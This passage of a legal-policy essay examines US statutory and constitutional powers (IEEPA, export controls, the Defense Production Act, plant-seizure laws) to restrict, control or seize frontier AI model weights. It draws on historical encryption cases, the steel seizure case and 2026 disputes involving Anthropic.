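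For decades these controls rested on statutes that expired unless Congress renewed them. When Congress missed a deadline, the President declared the lapse a national emergency and ordered the same regulations to continue. President Ford did this in 1976 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and President Reagan did it under IEEPA in 1983. Another lapse began in August 1994 and lasted until Congress revived the Export Administration Act in November 2000. The act lapsed again the following August, and President George W. Bush declared a new emergency that supported the rules until 2018. IEEPA therefore authorized ordinary export controls for about 23 of the 24 years from 1994 to 2018.

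Courts accepted the practice. Spawr Optical Research exported laser mirrors without a license during the 1976 lapse, and its owners argued there had been no real emergency. In 1982 a federal appeals court in California refused to second-guess the President on that point. It did review whether the controls were within the power Congress had delegated, and concluded that they were, partly because Congress had known of the practice and approved it.

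This long history shows that emergency law can support a large system of technology controls. But presidents used emergency law to continue a system that Congress had written, repeatedly renewed, and let lapse without trying to abolish. A president who used IEEPA to create a new control on AI models could not claim that kind of approval.

### When posting code counted as exporting it

Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption software as a weapon. Its arms export controls had their own statute, so they continued whenever the ordinary export law lapsed, as the 1980s law review article *Export Controls Under IEEPA* observed. In November 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department. This put it under emergency trade powers, because the department's export rules then depended on IEEPA.

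Commerce's new rules defined an export to include making encryption software available online to people outside the country, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad. Few people could take such precautions, and a federal district court in Ohio concluded in *Junger v. Daley* (1998) that almost any posting of such software on the internet was an export. The rules normally exempted software that was already public, but Commerce removed that exemption for encryption software.

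Printed code remained exempt from licensing. A reader in Moscow could buy a book containing an encryption program and type it into a computer, but an American needed a license to put the same program on a website. Government lawyers defended the distinction by arguing that converting printed code into electronic form took considerable skill. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), the federal district court in San Francisco replied that the foreigners who posed the greatest threat were also the most likely to make the effort.

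If the hypothetical developer had found its attack in 1997, it would not have needed a license to print a paper explaining the mathematics. It might have needed one to release working code, although the rules were written for programs that encrypt data and would have applied less clearly to a program that only broke a cipher.

### What the encryption cases decided about IEEPA

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student and wanted to publish it. He argued, among other things, that IEEPA gave the government no authority over it. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel declined to decide whether President Clinton had exceeded his powers under the act, because the Supreme Court had recently discouraged such review without a constitutional claim. She did review the Commerce Department's regulations, and she upheld the department's authority on each point Bernstein raised.

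She first found that the phrase "any interest" was broad enough to include software bound for foreign countries, without identifying a particular foreigner with a stake in Snuffle. Her reasoning would help a government that wanted to treat an online release of model weights as covered property, but it was brief and relied on an appeals court's reading of the older wartime law.

Bernstein also cited IEEPA's exemption for personal communications. Patel thought the exemption was too narrow to cover software in general, and noted that billions of dollars might be at stake in encryption exports.

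Patel never decided whether software qualified for the exemption for informational materials. She relied instead on an exception to it for items controlled under two sections of the Export Administration Act. Bernstein argued that this exception covered only items on the control list in April 1994, when Congress last amended the clause, and that encryption software was not on the list then. Patel answered that Congress was unlikely to have frozen a list designed to change with the needs of national security.

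That answer is the government's best judicial support for arguing that the exception now follows the current export statute. But the government would have to go further and apply the reference to a different law after Congress has repealed the old one. The parties in *Bernstein* also did not dispute that encryption was controlled under the two sections, even though the act containing them had lapsed and the regulations were operating under IEEPA. A developer today would certainly dispute the equivalent point.

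Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post several encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five he submitted were on its control list, but that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook containing code. Junger argued that the President had exceeded his authority under IEEPA, but the Ohio court held that it had no jurisdiction to review that claim and noted that he had not argued its merits in his briefs.

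Philip Karn's case decided nothing about IEEPA, though it is often listed with the other two. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier, but that a diskette holding source code printed in the book was a "defense article". The federal district court in Washington ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) because the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing that designation. By the time he appealed, the Commerce Department had taken over these export controls. The appeals court, in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), sent the case back for the lower court to consider Commerce's new rule.

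The three cases therefore produced only one reasoned decision on the exemptions, from a trial judge. The courts' reluctance to review the President's use of IEEPA is also harder to defend now that the Supreme Court has reviewed such a use in the tariff case, *Learning Resources*.

Bernstein won his free speech claim, while Junger and Karn lost theirs at trial. An appeals court affirmed Bernstein's victory in May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, but later withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 Commerce relaxed the rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code if they notified the government. That year another appeals court ruled in Junger's favor that the First Amendment protects source code, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

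Treasury also applied IEEPA to scientific papers. In 2003 it told the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, that it could publish papers by authors in Iran but needed a license to edit them, because editing was a service. Publishers and scientists objected, and in April 2004 Treasury allowed the society's normal editing and peer review. Even at its strictest, the policy concerned dealings with people in a sanctioned country and did not stop American engineers from publishing their own work.

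### The export statute of 2018

Congress ended the reliance on declared emergencies with the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. The act has no expiry date. It kept the existing regulations in force and required the government to identify emerging technologies essential to national security and control their export.

The new law gives Commerce authority over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or for what purpose, within one foreign country, so the term does not cover a transfer between two American companies in California. The law also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, and some kinds of help that Americans give to foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services.

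Commerce's regulations also exclude most published technology and software, and posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. A researcher may even send an unpublished paper to a foreign journal if the aim is to make it public. Under these rules, the hypothetical developer could ordinarily publish an explanation of its attack without a license.

Commerce could rewrite the exclusion for published information, as it did for encryption in 1996. The government would then be defending a licensing rule for publication much like the one it defended unsuccessfully in *Bernstein*, though the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, unlike IEEPA, has no exemption for informational materials.

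### The January 2025 rule on weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, Commerce used the 2018 act to add model weights to the export control list. The entry was part of a larger rule on AI chips, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 reporting order. Sending such weights to almost any country would have required a license, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. The rule also set security standards for storing the weights abroad.

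Commerce did not control open models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of freely published weights outweighed the risks. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would have protected little when foreign buyers could download a more capable open model.

The hypothetical developer would have needed a license to sell a copy of its new model to a bank in Singapore, even if the bank promised to guard the files, but not to post the weights for anyone in the world to download. The rule guarded against theft and careless sales of weights that a company already wanted to keep private, but it did nothing to make an unwilling company keep its weights secret.

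The rule never took practical effect for weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

### Controls on weights since then

Commerce's next attempt, an order of 12 June 2026, applied only to Anthropic and barred it from giving foreigners unlicensed access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export even if the public list does not require one. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), the stated concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models.

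The order did not bar American customers from using the models, but they lost access in the shutdown because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A rule that restricts only foreigners can therefore affect Americans in much the same way as a domestic ban.

The letter also applied export law to the use of a model on the company's own servers, where the weights never move. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called that step unprecedented. The House had passed a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled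 items through the internet or cloud services. A company could cite the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover such access, although courts give limited weight to bills that Congress has not enacted.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In late June it allowed a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June it withdrew the remaining license requirements, 18 days after imposing them (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In a statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to other users (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

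Commerce issued another rule in November 2026, but it mainly concerns hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new license requirements for advanced chips, including those in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Such a rule may make it harder for a Chinese company to run stolen weights, but it does not specify how American developers must guard them.

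No entry on the public control list is now in effect for frontier model weights as such. General export rules still apply to unpublished weights, so a developer may need a license to send them to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company or a foreign military intelligence service. Commerce could also send another letter at any time. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the June letter became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Other companies may therefore have received letters without outsiders knowing.

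### Secrecy between Americans

A president would have strong precedents for using emergency trade powers to control the transfer of model weights abroad, and good ones for controlling access by foreign nationals in the United States. There is very little precedent for using those powers to stop two American companies or researchers from exchanging information at home in peacetime.

From 1933 to 1977, a president could use the Trading with the Enemy Act in any declared emergency, and the Act covered many purely domestic transactions. Roosevelt used it to close the banks in 1933 and to limit consumer credit in 1941. Despite this breadth, there is no well-known case of a president using it to silence American scientists, even during the first decades of the Cold War.

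The government did require secrecy in those decades, but under laws written for that purpose. The Atomic Energy Act's ban on disclosing nuclear weapons data applies to private citizens in peacetime. Bullock and colleagues list it among laws that might apply to AI, but consider that use somewhat unlikely without new legislation.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a closer counterexample. It made the government's power to order that inventions be kept secret permanent. The government can impose secrecy on a patent applicant for up to a year, even if it has no property interest in the invention, and can renew the order. Willful violations are punishable by up to two years in prison. Thousands of these orders are in force, although many cover inventions that the government sponsored. The hypothetical developer could avoid an order by not applying for a patent.

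In 1978 officials used the Invention Secrecy Act against cryptography research. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order that the National Security Agency had requested. The university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. The agency then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, and some did. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

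## Could the government take custody of model weights?

The cryptographers who sent papers to the National Security Agency in the 1980s kept their own copies and could still publish. A government that did not trust a company with a secret might want to hold the material itself. For model weights, custody could mean any of four things:

1. *A copy.* The government receives the files, and the company keeps its own.
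2. *Control.* The government decides who else may hold or use the files.
3. *Title.* The government becomes the owner.
4. *Operation.* The government runs the data centers and offices where the company keeps and uses the files.

A copy of the weights is the easiest form of custody to obtain. It would let an agency test the hypothetical developer's model, but the developer could still release the model.

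The Pentagon could place a rated order for a copy of a model's weights under Title I of the DPA. The developer could object that it has never supplied weights to anyone, though Commerce could direct it to accept the order. Officials might instead demand the files under section 705, arguing that weights are information. That would turn a power to study an industry, for example by asking steelmakers how much steel they can produce, into a power to collect its products. Section 705 also allows officials to inspect premises, so they would have a stronger case for examining the model at the company's office than for demanding the files.

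It is harder for the government to control everyone else's copies of the weights. Allocation orders are poorly suited to this, and export law and IEEPA mainly restrict dealings with foreigners. The government would need a power of seizure to own the weights or run the company's facilities.

### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

The DPA once authorized the government to requisition property. President Truman asked Congress for this power after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and Congress put it in Title II of the new act. The Congressional Research Service traces the DPA to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave President Roosevelt broad control over industry.

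Title II let the President requisition equipment, supplies and materials when the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. He had to pay for what he took. The government had to bring a condemnation case in court to take land and buildings.

If Title II were still in force, a government lawyer could argue that weights are supplies or materials, and the President could probably show an immediate need for one copy. Requisitioning every copy to lock them away would be harder, because the title concerned property the government needed to use.

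Title II ended on 30 June 1953. Congress has renewed Title I dozens of times since then without restoring Title II, so a court would be reluctant to read a requisition power into Title I's general words about allocation.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman took over most of the country's steel mills without using Title II, which was still in force. That seizure led to the leading case on the subject, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

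In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers of America could not agree on a new contract. The union planned to strike when the old one expired on 31 December. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal agency, and the union postponed the strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The companies wanted a larger price increase than the government would allow. The union then called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

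American troops were fighting in Korea at the time, and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that 84 percent of the national output of certain alloy steels was going into military goods. A few hours before the strike was to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep managing them on behalf of the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, acknowledging that Congress could reject it. Congress took no action.

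Truman had passed over three statutory routes:

- Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days. Congress had passed that law over his veto, and his lawyers argued that the union had already waited 99 days voluntarily.
- Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, he could have ordered steel for the armed forces and seized any plant that failed to deliver it.
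- Under Title II of the DPA, he could have gone to court to condemn the mills. The government called this procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either seizure statute. It argued instead that the Constitution gave the President inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Although the courts moved quickly, the case took eight weeks. On 30 April a district judge barred Sawyer from keeping the mills, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June.

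Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor emergencies. Black held that the President's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property to keep production going. He also held that the duty to execute the laws did not authorize the seizure, because Truman was carrying out his own policy, not one Congress had enacted.

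Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, pointing out that no statute prohibited the seizure, that it was temporary, and that Truman had promised to abide by whatever Congress decided. In his view, until Congress could act, the President was preserving defense programs it had already approved.

### Jackson's three categories

Courts and government lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general, argued that the President's power varies with what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three groups.

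1. *Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication.* The President has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
2. *Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.* The President can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight" where his authority may overlap with that of Congress. The outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
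3. *The act is incompatible with what Congress has expressed or implied.* The President's power is at its weakest, and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third group. He wrote that Congress had already set procedures for seizing industrial property and that Truman had chosen not to follow them.

A seizure of the hypothetical developer's weights would belong in the first group only if it met the terms of a statute still in force. Otherwise, the government would argue for the second group, because Congress has never decided who may hold model weights and copying them would not put the developer out of business.

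The developer would argue for the third group. It could point out that Congress has set conditions for taking over factories, let the DPA's requisition title lapse, and enacted IEEPA in 1977 without the power to take ownership. The lapse is weaker evidence than the 1947 vote, since Congress may drop a wartime power because the war is ending. Still, the laws look much like those Jackson relied on. A court would probably put an order to surrender every copy in the third group, though there is a somewhat better case for putting a demand for a single copy in the second.

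A true emergency could change the result. Justices Harold Burton and Tom Clark both voted against Truman, but Burton left open what the President might do about an imminent invasion or attack, and Clark thought that where Congress has set no procedure, the President's power depends on the gravity of the situation. Federal agents who disconnected the developer's servers while a foreign intelligence service was copying the weights would have a much better case than agents who seized the servers to prevent the developer from publishing its encryption attack next month.

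### Freezing property under IEEPA

IEEPA lets the President control some property without taking title to it. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, officials can block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The owner then cannot sell, move or use the property without a license. Since 2001, officials have also been able to block property during an investigation.

If a court accepted that foreigners had an interest in the developer's weights, a blocking order could stop the company from releasing the model or even running it. The government would not receive a copy, but it could offer a license on the condition that the company keep every copy with an approved host, which would give officials a good deal of control.

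The same section lets the President "direct and compel" a transfer of property, and a more aggressive lawyer might argue that this includes a transfer to the government. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) gives little support for making an American company hand its own property to a federal agency. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed American hostages in Tehran, but those assets belonged to Iran and went back to Iran or toward settling claims against it. The argument is weaker still because Congress deals with confiscation in a separate clause.

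Congress added that clause in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It lets the President confiscate property and transfer title to an agency when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by foreigners. The property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that the President determines planned, authorized, aided or engaged in the hostilities or attack.

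President George W. Bush used the clause on 20 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. He gave the Treasury title to blocked accounts in the United States that belonged to the Iraqi government, its central bank, two other banks and its oil marketing organization. He exempted diplomatic funds and money that courts had already set aside for certain judgments. The seized money was to help the Iraqi people and pay for reconstruction.

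The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 could satisfy the requirement of armed hostilities. The clause would still not cover the hypothetical developer, because it is an American company and did not take part in hostilities against the United States. Foreign shareholders do not make it a foreign organization. If an Iranian state bank owned some of its stock, the President might be able to confiscate those shares, but the weights would still belong to the company. He might also be able to confiscate a copy of the weights that Iranian hackers had stolen and stored on a server in Virginia.

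Under a related policy provision in the U.S. Code, *Multinational economic embargoes against governments in armed conflict with the United States*, the President is to seek the seizure of a country's foreign financial assets once American forces engage in hostilities against it. The provision does not mention American industry.

### The wider wartime power

The Trading with the Enemy Act has a broader vesting power, which Congress added in December 1941. It covers the property or interest of any foreign country or foreign national, even those that are friendly and uninvolved in the war. Since 1977 it has applied only "during the time of war", which lawyers generally take to mean a war that Congress has declared.

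In a declared war, the power could give the government a large share of an AI company. In 1942 the government seized nearly all the stock of General Aniline & Film, an American chemical and photographic company with German ties, and it kept control until 1965. If foreigners owned 60 percent of the hypothetical developer, the President could take their shares, elect new directors and have the company withhold its model. Taking a 5 percent foreign stake would only make the government a minority shareholder, with no right to the weights.

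The wartime act lets the government seize records about foreign transactions and foreign interests in property. Contracts with overseas customers would easily qualify, but a notebook explaining the encryption attack probably would not.

### Taking over a plant that refuses a defense order

The Selective Service Act's seizure clause, which Truman did not use in 1952, is still law. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3816 (*Utilization of industry*), the President may place a compulsory order for defense goods with a company. If the company refuses or fails to fill it, the President may take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and operate it. The government must pay fair rent. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

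Refusing an ordinary DPA priority order does not trigger this power. Officials must place the order under section 3816 and tell the company that they have done so. The section also has several limits that would matter to an AI developer:

- It covers "articles or materials" but does not mention services, so an order to run a model for the Pentagon might fall outside it.
- Congress must have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or for the former Atomic Energy Commission. A special military version of a model might qualify, but a program to protect banks and hospitals would not.
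- If an order is worth more than $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees of Congress and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Either chamber can disapprove the order during that time. A 1983 Supreme Court decision casts doubt on that one-chamber veto, though the waiting period may survive.

A separate clause of the law lets the President require steelmakers to set aside part of their output for military orders, and seize the plants of those that refuse. The law has no similar clause for software or computing.

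Section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, provides a second power. It applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" and has no dollar threshold or waiting period. The President may order necessary products or materials from any company able to make them. He may also seize a plant that can make arms, ammunition or other necessary supplies for the armed forces if its owner or operator refuses to fill an order or accept a reasonable price. During hostilities with Iran, a president could reasonably argue that this power was available without a declaration of war. The phrase "necessary supplies" might also include a model that the military needed, although the section was plainly written for factories.

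Both laws, like their predecessors, let the government take possession in order to get goods made. In 1944 President Roosevelt cited a 1940 seizure statute when he took over two plants in Owensboro, Kentucky, after finding that a labor disturbance threatened their operation. His order appears in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (W.D. Ky. 1944).

A developer could therefore avoid seizure by delivering what the government ordered. If the Pentagon demanded a copy of the weights, the company could supply it on time and then post the same files online. The government could use its seizure powers to keep the weights secret only if the company refused an order. For example, if the developer refused to make a version of the model without safeguards for the Pentagon, and the government took over the company's data center to produce it, the government would also gain physical control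 of the weights stored there.

Seizing the facility might not work if the developer rented its computers. Section 3816 covers a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. If the weights were in a cloud provider's data center, the President might be able to seize the developer's offices but not the building that held the files. Section 4882 is a little more flexible because it covers a company that owns or operates a plant.

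### Buying custody

A willing company could sell the government a copy of its model weights, an exclusive license or full ownership, and promise in the same contract not to publish. A voluntary deal would avoid most of the problems with compulsion, if officials had the money and the authority to spend it.

Section 303, in Title III of the DPA, covers purchases and subsidies. To use it, the President must personally determine that certain conditions exist, and support above $50 million for any one industrial shortfall requires an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the President can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense, and that presidents have done so fairly regularly.

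Title III is meant to correct shortages in domestic production. The hypothetical developer has already made its model and needs no help making more copies, so an ordinary defense contract would be a more natural way for the government to buy a copy. Title III would fit better if the company needed money for tools to replace vulnerable encryption.

The government has recently used section 303 to buy part of a company. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The deal positioned the department to become the company's largest shareholder. Section 303 does not expressly authorize buying stock, and members of Congress asked for more information about the deal's legal basis. The government's larger stake in the chipmaker Intel, announced the following month, relied mainly on semiconductor subsidies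 under a different law.

H.R. 7688, a bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would let the government use the DPA to acquire shares in a company, but not if that would leave it with 15 percent or more of the company. Officials would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on commercially reasonable terms, and then sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. The condition about private money would be hard to meet for a successful AI developer.

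Cost is another obstacle. The DPA Fund may carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money each year, which would buy 0.15 percent of a developer valued at $500 billion. Even the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for the DPA for fiscal year 2027 would buy about 6 percent, and the department wanted much of that money for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

Shares alone would not give the government any right to the weights, which belong to the company. An investment agreement could add such rights, for example by requiring federal approval before the company released a model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as already on a path of "soft-nationalization" and cites the 2023 reporting order. Approval rights would fit that description better than the reporting order, which left every decision about the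 weights to the company.

The DPA would also give the government bargaining power if a foreign company wanted to buy the hypothetical developer. A permanent part of the act lets the President block foreign acquisitions that threaten national security, so officials could demand limits on access to the weights as a condition of approval. They would not have this leverage if the developer stayed under American control.

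### Copies, computers and people

Taking the weights would keep the model secret only if the government found every copy. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A company that serves a model to customers may keep copies in several data centers, along with backups and versions saved during training. Officials could inspect logs and require sworn statements about deletion, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. They would have the best chance of finding every copy before the model's release, when fewer machines hold the files.

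Deletion would also leave the company with its training data, software and experience, so it could train a similar model within months unless another order stopped it.

Hardware needs would not prevent the government from testing a seized model. Six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold the one-terabyte file, and a single server with eight would leave some memory for running it. Serving the model to many users or training a successor would take thousands of chips, as well as software that the developer may have written for its own machines.

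The most difficult part of a seizure would be getting the company's staff to cooperate. In 1952 Commerce Secretary Sawyer could keep the steel mills running because the managers obeyed him and the steelworkers wanted the government in charge. When the district judge ruled against the seizure, the workers walked out within minutes. Neither of the plant-seizure laws lets the President conscript a company's researchers.

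In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, argues that seizure would destroy much of what the government wanted. A model may fall behind its competitors within a quarter, and progress depends on knowledge that researchers have never written down. Many of the most valuable researchers are rich enough to quit, and California does not enforce agreements that would bar them from joining a rival. In jhallard's scenario, government pressure leads to departures, then to slower research, worried investors and lost customers, leaving officials in control of a company no longer at the frontier.

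A government seizure is still hypothetical, and the evidence on how researchers would respond is mixed. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, yet by June the company had models that the Commerce Department considered powerful enough to restrict. Anthropic never had to retrain a model against its will or accept federal managers, however, so its experience is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a seizure.

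A government that wanted only secrecy might tolerate slower progress at the company. Officials trying to keep a dangerous model off the market for six months would not need the staff to invent a better one. Resignations would still make the encryption attack harder to keep secret, because every researcher who understood it would leave with that knowledge.

jhallard expects researchers to lose some of this bargaining power as AI automates more of their work. A laboratory run by 15 executives would be easier for officials to manage than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable specialists. Fewer people might also learn of a discovery in the first place, which would do more to keep it secret than possession of the weights.

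## How would courts judge an AI secrecy order?

No court is known to have ruled on an order to keep an AI model secret. The best guidance comes from older cases on presidential power and from 2026 rulings in disputes over tariffs, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a California oil pipeline.

### The first weeks

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 the Commerce Department orders the hypothetical developer not to publish, release or describe its model or its attack on encryption until 30 June. The developer could publish anyway and argue at its criminal trial that the order was invalid. That defense would probably fail if the government had already obtained an injunction under section 706 of the DPA, because people must generally obey a judge's order until a court lifts it, even if the order was wrong. Most executives would rather comply under protest and sue, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic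 to do if the Pentagon issued a DPA order.

The developer would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts up to 14 days, and then for a preliminary injunction, which can last until final judgment. A judge would consider how likely the developer was to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm while waiting, and how suspending the order would affect the government and the public. Courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, which helps the developer. But publication can't be undone either, and it would let criminals use the attack against any hospital that had not yet replaced its encryption. Leaving the order in force by mistake would delay public knowledge of the attack by a few months. Many judges would leave the order in place at least until they had seen the government's evidence.

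Anthropic sought quick relief from two courts in March 2026 after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. It challenged one designation before Judge Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, who ruled for the company on 26 March. It challenged the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April refused to suspend it. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The court also called the legal questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so a developer with a serious legal argument can still be denied early relief.

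Both suits began on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The San Francisco case took 171 days to reach a final ruling and the Washington case took 200, even with an expedited schedule. If the hypothetical developer sued on 5 January and its case moved at those speeds, the ruling would come on 25 June or 24 July. The order would expire on 30 June. A court can decide a dispute over an expired order if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end before it could be fully litigated, but by then the developer would already have been silent for six months.

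### Who can sue

The developer can sue, and its researchers can too if the order restricts what they may publish. Customers who lose access to a model also have a reasonable claim. TikTok users won their case in 2020, and Legion LegalTech sued over the June 2026 export order against Anthropic.

People who only want to read the paper are in a weaker position to sue. The Constitution protects a right to receive information, but the Supreme Court held in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that listeners must show a concrete connection to a particular speaker. If the order is secret and the company willingly obeys it, nobody else may know enough to bring a case.

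The developer would sue the Secretary of Commerce or the Treasury, not the President. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), rejected the government's argument that she could not declare a presidential directive unlawful. She wrote that Trump was not a party and that Anthropic wanted to stop agencies from carrying out his directive. She cited *Youngstown*, in which the steel companies sued the Commerce Secretary.

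### Can judges review the President's findings?

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or unlawful. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under that law. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that a President who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review a choice a statute leaves to the President's discretion. Lin relied on *Dalton* to reject Anthropic's claim that Trump lacked the power to make every agency stop using the company's products, but she still ruled against agencies that had obeyed him. The hypothetical developer should therefore challenge the order that Commerce or Treasury sends it.

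In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency under IEEPA. The Supreme Court did not have to decide that point, because it could interpret the rest of the statute itself. Similarly, a judge in a secrecy case would probably accept the President's view that foreign hackers pose an unusual threat, then decide independently whether a foreigner has an interest in the weights and whether IEEPA exempts the developer's paper.

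Title I of the DPA gives the President more discretion. He may allocate materials and services as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate". A court would seldom question his view of what national defense requires, but it could still decide whether a ban on publication is an allocation.

Another part of the DPA, on foreign acquisitions, expressly bars courts from reviewing the President's findings. In 2012 President Obama used that part to order Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The appeals court in Washington held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that it could still hear the company's complaint about unfair procedure, and that the government should have given Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. Title I does not expressly bar judicial review, so the developer would start from a better position than Ralls did.

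One of the statutes used against Anthropic also restricts review when officials limit disclosure of their decision. An analysis in Lawfare argued that this restriction might apply only to the choice to limit disclosure, so the supply-chain finding could still be challenged. Judges tend to look for such readings when the alternative is no review.

A finding can be very short even when courts can review it. Lin faulted Defense Secretary Hegseth for asserting, without discussion, that no less intrusive measure was available, but the statute in that case required him to send Congress a discussion of the alternatives. Title I has no such requirement, so a finding as brief as the one Trump made on medical supplies in 2020 might survive review.

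### Procedure and secret evidence

Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations under the act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, the part of the Administrative Procedure Act on how agencies make rules and decide cases. Section 709 instead requires at least 30 days for public comment, which officials can postpone for a temporary regulation in urgent circumstances. Sections 701 to 706, on judicial review, still apply. Commerce could therefore issue a temporary secrecy rule for all AI developers before hearing from them, but a court could strike the rule down as arbitrary or beyond what the statute allows.

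The exemption would deny a developer one useful argument when challenging a regulation. Section 558 forbids agencies to impose sanctions outside the authority Congress gave them, and Lin used it against nine agencies that had cut off Anthropic. But the developer could make much the same argument under section 706, and the exemption may not cover an order to a single company, because such an order is not a regulation.

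The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives challengers fewer grounds to sue, because it exempts actions taken under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act's procedural rules and all of its provisions on judicial review. That leaves challengers mainly with constitutional claims and the difficult argument that an agency plainly exceeded its powers. Officials who expect a lawsuit may therefore prefer an export control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

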